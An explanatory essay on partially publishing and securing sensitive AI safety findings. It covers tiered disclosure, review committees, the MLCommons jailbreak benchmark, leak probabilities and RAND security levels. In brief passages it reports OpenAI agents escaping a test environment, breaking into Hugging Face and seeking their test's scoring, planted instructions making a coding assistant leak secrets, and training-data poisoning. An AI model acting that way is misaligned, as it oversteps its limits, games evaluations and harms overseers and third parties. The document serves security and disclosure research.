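| Public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details | The material they removed |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders on agreed terms | The material and every copy or login they hand out |
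| Delayed release | The fact that the finding exists and the reason for waiting, with the rest to follow | Everything withheld, until its release |

Navaie compares partial publication to practice in the drug industry, where companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. AI safety researchers would likewise publish enough for others to judge a claim but withhold the details someone would need to reproduce the danger. This works well when the evidence is separate from those details, but badly for capability insights, because nobody can assess a claim that a certain trick makes training cheaper without knowing the trick.

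Researchers can combine the levels. They might redact a paper, show the missing parts to reviewers and set a date for releasing them. But every level, even delayed release, requires researchers to announce that the finding exists. Under the secrecy rules at MIRI and Conjecture, by contrast, outsiders might never learn that a project had taken place.

Even full publication creates some security work. Someone has to check the files for leftover passwords and for deleted text that survives in a document's editing history. Navaie also wants researchers to publish a "hash" of each important file, a short string computed from its contents. Altering the file changes the hash, so readers can recompute it to check that they have the original.

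### The review procedure

Under Navaie's procedure, researchers who want to restrict part of a finding need approval from a committee of at least three people: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert on the subject. If the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert, but it must still name an outside reviewer if the study claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. When someone will use that claim to justify deploying a model, the decision goes to a standing body that keeps minutes, like a medical research ethics board.

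The committee completes and signs a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether redaction, combining results or controlled access would reduce the risk
- which of the four levels applies
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

An incomplete case for restricting a finding favours publishing it. Conjecture's policy attached no date to its secrets.

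A public log then records the level, the kinds of material withheld, the reconsideration date and the names of the committee members. Outsiders can object that the restriction is too broad or has continued past its reconsideration date, or that the committee was not independent enough. If they do, a new committee reviews the decision, and at least half of its members took no part in the original one.

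The procedure has obvious weaknesses. The lead researcher helps to judge a restriction on their own work, and Navaie does not specify a voting rule or who chooses the other members. A laboratory could meet every requirement with a committee of friendly outsiders. The main safeguard is that members sign publicly and so risk their reputations.

The log would also be useful to an attacker, because it would name people who have seen sensitive material and roughly describe what they saw. An organisation that published one would have to help protect the accounts and devices of the people named, including any outside expert whose university may have poor security.

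A log entry can also be an attention hazard. Navaie thinks an organisation can announce a restriction and the basic reason for it without undermining the restriction. That seems right for jailbreak prompts, since everyone knows they exist. The claim is doubtful for capability insights, because a competitor would be very interested to learn that a leading laboratory had withheld a training method.

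The procedure is one part of a code that Navaie calls a well-specified proposal and "not a validated intervention". The code's only trial so far tested whether people could score papers against its principles, not whether the committee or the log would work. A laboratory that adopted the code alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided, so Navaie suggests that conferences, funders and regulators build it into their requirements. The general idea has some wider support. Drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) called for "transparent and tiered disclosure" of risk assessments in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

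### Redaction in the MLCommons benchmark

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from October 2026, is a fairly thorough example of redaction. MLCommons tested eight open-weight models on 264 hazardous requests, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

MLCommons published its scoring rules, the error rates of its automated judges and an overall result for each model. It published results for each kind of hazard and type of attack only as averages over all the models. It withheld the rewritten prompts, the code, the identity of the attacks and the settings of the language models that judged the answers. Readers also cannot see how a particular model did on a particular hazard, information that might help an attacker choose a target.

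MLCommons treated every release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. This approach is more cautious than weighing expected benefit against expected harm. Among other things, MLCommons asked whether the content had any lawful use and whether attackers mainly lacked information or mainly lacked materials. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages over all models.

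MLCommons reached a different view on child sexual exploitation, although it scrutinised that category just as closely and such content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to this abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future. The decision depended on who could use the results as well as on how severe the hazard was.

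MLCommons withheld some material for reasons that have little to do with misuse. It kept the prompts secret partly to stop developers from training their models to pass the test. It did not yet trust the detailed results for each model, because the automated judges made too many errors and there were only 24 original requests for each hazard, so it held those results back too. It gave these reasons separately, so readers can tell which restrictions should end when the measurements improve.

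The security work includes storing the prompts, answers, human ratings and scores safely and controlling which auditors see them. Someone also has to check that readers cannot work out the redacted figures from the published ones. Suppose a benchmark reports that eight models gave unsafe answers to an average of 20% of questions about weapons, and a later edition adds a ninth model and reports 24%. If nothing else has changed, readers can calculate the ninth model's withheld score as 9 × 24 − 8 × 20, or 56%, although neither average reveals it alone.

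### Controlled access to data on protein screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, examined whether AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that the software missed them. Thousands of redesigned versions got through. A team from several sectors then developed and deployed better screening algorithms.

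The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025 with some information missing. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the researchers and the journal restricted access to the data and software. They asked a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to decide who has a legitimate need for access.

This was a good case for partial publication because a fix existed, but the withheld data could still help someone who ordered from a company that had not installed the fix. Having an independent third party decide who gets the data also makes it harder for authors to turn down a critic simply because they dislike criticism.

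The gatekeeper's job is ongoing. It has to confirm that applicants are who they claim to be, since an attacker could pose as a university researcher. It also has to decide what each person may receive, keep records, and store the material safely for as long as anyone might ask for it. If it sends out files, it cannot reliably get them back, so it may prefer to let people work on computers it controls, though this costs more and limits what they can do. Security staff can do much of this work, but they would need a biologist to judge whether a request makes scientific sense.

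### Delayed release and the problem of whom to tell

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was a form of delayed release, as was the agreement to withhold the sequence of botulinum toxin H until a treatment existed. A delay is most useful when somebody uses the time to repair the flaw, so the researchers have to find a company that will take their report seriously.

Reporting a flaw to the company that sells the product can be difficult. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Jailbreaks were among the problems companies most often excluded, and were in scope only 27% of the time, compared with 90% for attacks that extract a copy of a model.

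A researcher who promises to publish a jailbreak "once the company has fixed it" may wait forever, particularly if the model is open-weight. Navaie's form accepts either a date or a condition, but always requiring a date would be safer, because a condition that is never met could keep the material secret indefinitely.

During the delay, someone has to keep the material secure and hand over responsibility when staff leave. They should also test whether the company's repair works and watch for signs that others have found the flaw, because further secrecy may then protect nobody. The company also needs to secure its inbox, which holds reports that may describe many flaws it has not yet repaired.

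### What outside assessors may disclose

Assessments by outsiders working inside an AI company need both controlled access and redaction. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines arrangements that give such assessors roughly the access of an employee. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to look for weaknesses in how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. That summer METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

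The assessors could tell the public nothing, announce only that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with evidence. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The assessors would control the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions, so readers would know whether the missing material matters without seeing it.

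The terms so far have been looser. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR also published a wider risk report that included its findings about Anthropic. That report omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but Charnock and colleagues think it is more important that companies cannot block publication. If companies mostly used the clause after bad reviews, people would still start to assume the worst about any blocked report, without knowing what had gone wrong.

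A company that hosts assessors has to vet them, issue them company-managed laptops, limit and record what they open, and be ready to cut off their access quickly. It may seat them away from unrelated projects and have lawyers check their notes before the notes leave the building. It may also ask them not to join a competitor for some time afterwards. Some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised.

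Charnock and colleagues justify most of these precautions by citing the risk to the company's intellectual property, though they also mention misuse. The same guards and laptops would protect both trade secrets and hazardous findings, so a company might need much of this security even if its assessors never saw anything hazardous. But a company that controls its assessors' notes too tightly can weaken their independence and make their report less valuable.

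### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The main drawback of partial publication is that readers have to trust evidence they cannot see. In the MLCommons benchmark, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. The models may have been robust, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused regardless of its content. The automated judges may also have made mistakes. Outsiders could start to separate these explanations if they had the prompts and answers, but they cannot do so from the published averages.

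MLCommons says it will show the evidence to authorised auditors and researchers. By the time of publication, one of its member organisations had reviewed the attack code. That is better than no review, though a member is not fully independent. An organisation that withholds files can also publish their hashes. An auditor who later sees the files can then confirm that nobody has changed them, but not that they were accurate.

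Even fully published work may go unchecked. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie examined ten alignment papers: four on RLHF, three on safety testing, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check runs from 0 to 27.8%.

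When a sample contains no positive cases, the upper end of this kind of interval depends only on the number of papers, *n*:

*3.84 / (n + 3.84)*

With 30 papers and still no positive cases, it would fall to about 11%. Navaie is working on a study of at least that size, in which two people classify each paper. Navaie classified all ten pilot papers alone, so we can't tell how often another reader would have disagreed.

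Navaie argues that even if the upper figure is right, independent verification cannot be common. That is probably true, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. If one alignment paper in five reported an outside check, a random sample of ten would contain none about 11% of the time, and the interval doesn't account for classification errors. Papers also can't cite replications done after they are published, so the pilot will have missed most ordinary replications.

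Navaie also scored eight influential papers on a scale from 0 to 2, and a second person scored three of them. The average scores for independent verification were 0 for safety testing, 0.75 for RLHF, and 1 for both the one interpretability paper and the one robustness paper, although Navaie describes them as near zero in every group. A score of 1 means strong internal checks but no outside ones, so the results still suggest that outside checks are rare, and they show that some authors test their own work rigorously.

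If so, withholding details from publication hinders verification less than it seems to. A redacted paper whose full evidence goes to one competent and hostile reviewer may receive more scrutiny than an open paper that nobody tries to reproduce. In the botulinum case, other groups found the errors after they received samples, which did not need to be available to everyone. For this to work, the reviewer has to be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

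### When the hazard may be a pretext

Partial publication also makes it easier to hide an embarrassing result behind a claim of danger. Navaie's proposal does not fully deal with this, because it uses the same four levels for hazardous information and commercial secrets. Navaie writes at one point that the log should record why material is withheld, but the procedure does not require entries to include the reason. Adding a separate field for the reason, with hazard and commercial confidentiality as different answers, would be an easy improvement.

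Findings about AI safety can also stay unpublished even when no one claims that publishing them would be dangerous. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to defeat the safeguards of several AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The participants found 139 new ways past the safeguards, but the finished report never came out.

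According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report went unpublished because officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirms that the report documented the flaws and remained unpublished. As for the motive, the participant only notes that it was January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. There is therefore good evidence that NIST did not publish the report, but the political explanation rests on unnamed sources.

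Navaie's log alone would probably not have exposed this. An entry appears only after someone asks a committee to restrict a finding, so if an official withholds a report without asking, the log looks the same as if the study had never happened.

A register of studies would have helped more. Navaie's code separately asks researchers to register their plans before they begin, and anyone who compared such a register with the log would have found a study with neither a report nor a recorded restriction. About 40 participants and several company representatives knew about the exercise, but WIRED did not publish the story until August 2025. A register would have shown people without inside contacts sooner that a report was missing, though not why. WIRED learned of the reported motive from people who knew about the matter, and strict need-to-know rules would have discouraged them from talking.

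Officials could also have claimed that the report was too dangerous to publish. A list of 139 working methods is a believable reason to redact the report but a poor reason to withhold all of it, since NIST could have published the number of methods and the kinds of systems tested without describing any attack. Participants also reportedly found parts of NIST's own framework for assessing AI risks too vague to use, and publishing that finding would have been awkward for NIST but wouldn't have helped an attacker. Navaie's form includes a question about whether redaction would reduce the risk, so a conscientious outside reviewer should have objected to withholding the whole report, and anyone who approved the restriction would have had to sign it publicly.

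But a government can appoint reviewers who will not object, and it is not obliged to use Navaie's procedure or accept the result of an appeal. The procedure is more likely to restrain a laboratory that wants other researchers to believe its results. Publishing a suppressed government report would require someone outside the agency with the power to read it and order its release.

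## How sensitive findings leak and what protects them

A group that withholds a finding still has copies of it in notes, messages, programs and people's memories, and someone who wants the finding needs to get only one copy.

### The copies that one finding leaves behind

Suppose Ines, a researcher at a safety organisation, finds a general method for producing new jailbreaks. It works on open-weight models, so developers cannot fully fix the flaw. Her group publishes the success rate and keeps the method secret.

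Ines's notes are the oldest copy of the method. She wrote them in a shared document before anyone realised the method was sensitive, so the whole organisation may be able to open it. Someone has to move the notes to a folder that only a few people can open, and then look for other versions. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that drafts of conference talks and grant applications are easy to overlook. The report, written for the American research institute RAND, lists 44 ways an outsider could obtain an AI company's technical know-how, and most would also work against her group.

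Ines also asked a colleague about the method in the group chat. That message may stay in the archive for years, and anyone who steals one member's password can search for it. The group can limit who may read the channel, delete old messages automatically and require a second proof of identity at login. Discussing the method in person would be safer still.

To test the method, Ines wrote a program and saved it in the group's code repository, a shared store that keeps every past version. If she deletes the program from the current version, it remains in the earlier ones. Programmers also leave passwords in their code by mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved on the code-hosting site GitHub contain an unprotected password or similar secret, a rate that would put nearly three in a project with 500 changes. Sensitive projects therefore need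 their own repositories with separate access lists, and software can scan new code for passwords before anyone shares it.

The experiment ran on rented cloud computers, where the most likely failure is a wrong setting that exposes the stored results to the internet. More than 11% of reported American data breaches have involved an organisation accidentally disclosing its own data. A separate network that blocks unapproved outside connections makes such a mistake less serious. The group should also log who opens or copies each file. Logs do little to stop a theft, but the group would need them to work out what the thief took.

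Ines takes her laptop to conferences. She might lose it, put off installing a security update, or read her notes on a train where another passenger can see them. Device-management software lets the organisation require encryption and updates, and erase a missing laptop remotely. To keep other passengers from reading her notes, she needs a privacy screen and some common sense.

Sharing files with outsiders creates more copies that can leak. A contractor who rates the models' answers may keep files on a home computer after the job ends, and an expert who reviews the work may receive them through a poorly protected university email account. The group can check both people's backgrounds and keep the files on its own computers, and it should end their access the day they finish work. The contractor needs to see only the answers, because judging whether a model gave dangerous advice doesn't require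 knowing how the jailbreak works.

AI assistants are a newer way for findings to leak. An assistant that can read the whole repository may reveal parts of a secret project to a colleague who isn't allowed to open it. In 2025, researchers showed that planted instructions could make GitHub's assistant send out code and passwords from private repositories. An assistant should have no more access than the person using it, and for very sensitive work it should run on the group's own machines.

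AI agents may also go after research secrets on their own. METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Evaluators therefore have reason to keep scoring programs and answer keys where the model being tested cannot reach them.

If the method leaks anyway, the group needs to know who will cut off access, preserve the logs and warn the people at risk. Companies have routines for this, but most assume that the owner can make the stolen item useless, as by resetting a password. A leaked idea can't be disabled that way, so the right response may be to publish what defenders need.

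### What outsiders and staff could see at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint from the New York Times. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but not the public or the FBI. The theft became public in July 2024.

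Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* (2024) reports that the executives' reasons were that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and that they believed he was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The second reason is not very reassuring, because someone who cannot use a technical secret can sell it to someone who can. No public account describes exactly what the hacker read, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm the theft did. The theft does show that a hacker can steal research without obtaining the model itself.

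After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to OpenAI's board that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, a decision he called political. The company denied that his concerns had led to the firing and disputed his description of its security, including his account of the breach.

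More than two years later, in July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems with help from one of Anthropic's models. The flaw could have exposed OpenAI's internal conversations again, by giving the researchers full access to employees' messages on Slack, a commercial chat service. Other flaws would have exposed OpenAI's internal code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman described these findings in the New York Times on 29 September 2026, in an article that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Much of the article concerns AI models that escaped from tests.

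OpenAI's chief information security officer first told Hacktron it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, then apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed a user's chats on a compromised device. The report made no progress until one of the foundation's analysts contacted people he knew at OpenAI. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

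The article reports exploitable flaws, not a theft. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, and security researchers benefit from publicity. But OpenAI paid for both reports, so it evidently accepted that the flaws were real. It says it acted immediately on the reported flaws. On 3 November it announced that it was more than quadrupling its rewards for critical findings, with up to $172,000 for exceptional ones.

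Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that, according to five people familiar with the matter, employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. OpenAI kept much of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), some research documents were also available through GitHub and Slack, which became more worrying once AI agents could quickly find important pages that would have taken a person days of reading to find.

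OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither model weights nor all of its code. This fits with an earlier report. Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*, from July 2025, says that during development of the o1 model only vetted employees could discuss the project, and only in certain parts of the office. A company can guard one project closely while leaving hundreds of others open to most of its engineers. A safety researcher may first notice something hazardous in one of those open projects.

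On 13 October the US Justice Department announced that it had charged an OpenAI engineer, who had been arrested, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in a Reuters story carried by NDTV, he had also used an AI tool for employees to look for documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. He has not been convicted, and the documents concerned travel rather than research. If the allegations are true, though, he tried to get information by recording conversations and by querying an AI assistant for staff, and a password policy would not have prevented either.

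### Why ideas are harder to guard than model weights

The size of model weights helps protect them from theft. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the company limits traffic leaving its servers to one megabyte a second, copying the file takes about 23 days, long enough for somebody to notice. A one-page description of a training method passes through the same connection in a few thousandths of a second.

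Companies can keep weights on a few servers and off laptops altogether, which eliminates whole categories of attack. RAND's earlier work on weights requires this even at a fairly modest level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think ideas are extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to isolate this way because people need them to do their jobs. An engineer can use a model without seeing its weights, but can hardly improve a training method without knowing what it is.

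RAND found no strong relation between an idea's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism behind modern language models is among the most important inventions in the field, yet experts at RAND's workshop agreed that something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some ideas leak through the product itself. Once a company sells a model that reasons step by step before answering, competitors know that such models work.

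Findings can also leak when researchers change jobs. A company can take back a laptop and close an account, but a departing researcher still remembers how the best experiment worked. She may not realise that her former employer considers it secret, since much of what she knows feels like ordinary skill. In 2025 American prosecutors accused a technology company's employee of uploading its technical files before leaving to start his own company. Uploads leave records, but an employee who relies on memory might leave no evidence.

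Researchers may reveal sensitive findings without noticing. A stranger at a conference dinner can ask friendly, intelligent questions, and researchers are used to answering them because their field values open discussion. Spies use this technique deliberately, but a rival's engineer may also draw out information without planning to.

Some safety findings are easier to protect than this suggests. A test with thousands of questions about pathogens is too long to memorise and can stay on a server, so it resembles model weights more than a training trick. The same is true of the background documents for an evaluation. Ines's method is at the other extreme, and a paper's worth of prompts is in between. A group can therefore protect a test fairly well with technical controls, but it relies mostly on people's discretion to protect the one-sentence lesson it learned from the results.

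Some stolen ideas are hard to use. A better way to train models is worth little without computers, data and engineers, so mainly companies and states would want to steal it. However, amateurs could also use Ines's method.

Secrets also lose value at different speeds. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A secret technique that halves the computing power needed for training is therefore worth about eight months of the field's ordinary progress, and someone else will eventually find it. A flaw in an open-weight model matters for as long as people use that model. A group might sensibly relax its protection of the training technique after a year or two but keep protecting information about the flaw.

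### Thirty people with a one per cent chance each

The leak calculation given earlier for Conjecture's rules left out time. If *n* people each have a probability *p* of leaking it in any given year, and their leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *t* years is

*1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)*

Suppose *p* is 1%. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often researchers leak.

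| People who know | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 39% |
| 30 | 26% | 78% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

If thirty people each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret in any given year, the secret will probably last one year but not five. Telling only the three people who have to run the experiment reduces the five-year risk of a leak from 78% to 14%, which is the argument for the need-to-know rule. No plausible amount of training would make the other 27 reliable enough to include without adding risk.

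Staff turnover raises the long-term risk. If six of the 30 leave each year and the group tells their replacements the secret, 54 people know it by the fifth year. If former employees are as likely to leak as current ones, the five-year risk rises to about 88%. Many groups brief every newcomer on everything as a courtesy, which increases the risk of leaking hazardous findings.

A group can also tell each person only the parts of a finding they need to know. Ines could tell the contractor nothing about the method, give the engineer the program but not the theory behind it, and share the full account with only one colleague. Security specialists call this compartmentalisation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the central principle for protecting ideas. Conjecture's access lists are a simple version.

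The independence assumption fails if all 30 people use the same chat system, because one intruder can expose the secret however careful they are. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of a break-in each year, on top of each person's 1%. With 30 people, the total risk is about 30% a year. Reducing the group to three lowers it to about 8%, of which the people themselves account for only about 3%. At that point, moving the discussion off the chat system reduces the risk more than excluding anyone else.

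In the extreme case, each person's entire 1% comes from a single weakness that all of them share. The chance of a leak would then be 1% a year whether three people knew or 300, and need-to-know rules would barely change it. Real groups fall between this case and full independence. When people share weaknesses, treating their individual risks as independent overstates how often something leaks and hides the possibility that a great deal will leak at once.

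People also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose 29 of the 30 have a 0.5% chance each and one has a 15.5% chance, which keeps the average at 1%. The group's yearly risk is about 27%, almost the same as before, but excluding that one person cuts it to 13.5%. An attacker will look for such a person, perhaps someone with debts or a grievance. The probabilities can also rise together, for example after dismissals or a bitter dispute about the organisation's direction. So a group has to consider whom it tells and how it treats them, as well as how many it tells.

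The formula also counts all leaks equally, regardless of who receives the information, so a remark to a spouse who works as a gardener counts as much as an email to a foreign intelligence service.

### RAND's five security levels

The protection needed depends on the likely attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five classes of attack by the people, time and money behind them, and matches each to a security level. The later RAND report builds on this one.

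| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Approximate scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and attacks sent out at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
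| 4 | Leading state hacking groups on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on their highest priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

An insider is someone with legitimate access who leaks or misuses information, on purpose or by mistake. Insiders belong in level 3 despite having far less money than a criminal syndicate, because they start with access that the syndicate would have to steal. Defending against each takes a similar investment, but some of the measures differ.

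No security level guarantees protection. RAND describes each of the first four as likely to stop all or most of the matching attackers. It says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations. The strongest states can carry out level 4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a large AI company could reasonably expect to face one. They reserve level 5 operations for a handful of targets.

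AI may be changing which attackers belong in each class. Hacktron's researchers used a rival company's model to help them break into OpenAI. If models can do work that used to require a team of specialists, a group with a level 2 budget might carry out a level 3 attack. The levels would still describe how strong a defence is, but a company would need a higher level to keep out the same people.

The levels also help a group judge whether its precautions fit the finding. Amateurs and criminals could use Ines's method, so levels 2 and 3 are a reasonable target. A major capability insight might interest a foreign government, and precautions meant to stop amateurs and criminals would then not be enough.

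### Applying the levels to research findings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale in July 2026 to what they call algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes AI systems more efficient or capable. In the vocabulary of AI safety, these are mostly capability insights. Of the 44 routes of attack they list, 38 come from the 2024 report, including stolen passwords, bribes and tampered equipment. The other six are specific to ideas:

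- former employees
- questions disguised as ordinary conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden recorders and cameras inside it
- reading over somebody's shoulder
- training data that an attacker has poisoned so that a model later gives secrets away

Spies have long known all but the last of these. In 1945, for example, the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which went undetected until 1952.

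RAND's lower security levels consist mostly of good office practice. Level 2 includes encrypted devices, training, sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and a proper procedure for departing staff. At level 3, an organisation labels its documents by sensitivity, divides secret work into formal compartments, bans personal devices for AI research and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. RAND compares this to what defence contractors and other regulated businesses already do.

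Above level 3, security measures begin to affect people's private lives. Level 4 requires networks with no outside connection, searches of people leaving the workspace, strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. It also includes deliberately planting false details, which can reveal the source of a leak if they turn up elsewhere. At level 5, nobody may work on the most sensitive ideas from home, some staff might live on site, and no one may belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. The last rule would be especially damaging in research, where progress often comes from combining ideas from separate teams.

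The evidence for these recommendations is expert opinion. RAND consulted 20 specialists, half of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and interviewed eight experts afterwards. They rated how feasible each attack would be and how well each defence would work. Most were security professionals; only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, and only one listed AI safety. They agreed that people are the main danger and that level 2 is worthwhile. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded, soundproofed rooms essential against states, while some conventional cybersecurity experts doubted that such measures were worth the cost. Nobody has tested whether an organisation that follows the level 3 list has fewer leaks.

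Applying the scheme to other safety findings requires some judgment, because the attackers may differ, and so may how long a finding needs protection. The leak routes should be much the same, since a spy can overhear a jailbreak as easily as a training trick. RAND deals almost entirely with keeping ideas secret, so a safety group would need other measures against tampering, such as independent copies of its results.

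Strict security can also suppress legitimate complaints. Recording every document that staff open makes it easier to catch a spy, but also to identify an employee who told a regulator that a safety result had disappeared. RAND seems right to put protected channels for whistleblowers at level 2, before most of the monitoring begins.

Other recent work focuses on computer systems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is the first revision of a detailed standard for RAND's highest security level. It addresses the security of data centres, so it is likely to protect model weights better than what researchers say in conversation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published a plan to restrict network access across its research systems, confine the programs that its models run, test its defences automatically and centralise incident response. Those measures would both contain its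 agents and protect findings stored on its computers. Reuters reported that the company had also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

### A small charity and a large laboratory

Ines's group might be a charity with 12 employees or a department of a company with thousands, and the two would have different vulnerabilities.

The charity's main advantage is its small size. Everyone knows who is working on what, so it can easily keep a method to three people. It probably has no valuable model weights, and few criminals have heard of it. But it may have nobody whose main job is security. Its staff may use their own laptops, and the person who manages the accounts may also organise the annual retreat. It may be unable to stop a professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000.

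A large laboratory can afford specialists, separate networks and people to watch the logs at night. But it has far more to steal, more employees for an attacker to approach and more old systems that nobody fully understands. Commercial pressure also makes security harder. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. One former employee's opinion doesn't show how OpenAI makes decisions, but the incentive he describes is real, and it is much weaker for a charity with no product to release.

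A commercial chat service is usually a sensible choice for a charity, because the provider has better security engineers than the charity could hire. The same service can be a poor choice for a leading AI company. A Hacktron researcher asked OpenAI, "Why are you using Slack to build your nuclear Manhattan projects?" Such a company collects enough secrets in one archive to justify a much more expensive attack.

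The most useful thing a charity can do is hold less sensitive information. It can delete raw results when a study ends, stop collecting details it does not need, and run the most sensitive tests on a laboratory's computers. Running tests there matters because an evaluation charity may hold information about several companies' models. Someone who cannot break into the companies' systems might try the charity's instead, and its obscurity would not protect it then.

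A charity can meet most of level 2 and may be able to meet parts of level 3. It probably should not keep a finding that needs level 4 protection, and ideally would have recognised this before starting the project. It could give a dangerous evaluation result to a government body or a well-defended company. A capability insight is harder to hand over safely, because the organisations best able to protect it include the AI companies most likely to use it.

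## Why research groups seek security specialists and how many they have found

A research group that doesn't know how to protect a sensitive finding can try to hire a security specialist. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Zabel and Muehlhauser, who then worked at Open Philanthropy, suggested that people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks (GCRs) consider training in information security. These risks include engineered pandemics and disasters caused by advanced AI. They suggested this partly because Open Philanthropy had been looking for a specialist since February 2018 and had not found one.

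### The argument of 2019

One of the argument's four premises is that people trying to prevent a catastrophe sometimes have to handle information that could help to cause one. In biosecurity, for example, someone who studies how well the world could develop drugs and vaccines against different pathogens may note weaknesses in the present system so that others can repair them, but an attacker could use the same notes to find where the defences are weakest.

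Another premise is that capable attackers want such information. Zabel and Muehlhauser had the impression that many national-security experts on biology believe some states are running weapons programmes. They also thought states were the most likely to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, so the attackers who most want the information may also be the most able to steal it. This evidence is second-hand, which is hard to avoid because governments rarely announce such programmes.

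They also assumed, with little argument, that researchers cannot protect the information alone. This is surely true against a determined intelligence service, but it is less clear for findings that interest only amateurs and ordinary criminals, because a small charity can meet most of RAND's second security level with good office practice.

The last premise is that suitable specialists are scarce and will remain so. If all four premises hold, a person who cares about these risks and learns security could do a lot of good. But Zabel and Muehlhauser expected the training to be very hard, did not know how many people would succeed, and advised against switching careers unless one could accept not having a relevant job within a couple of years.

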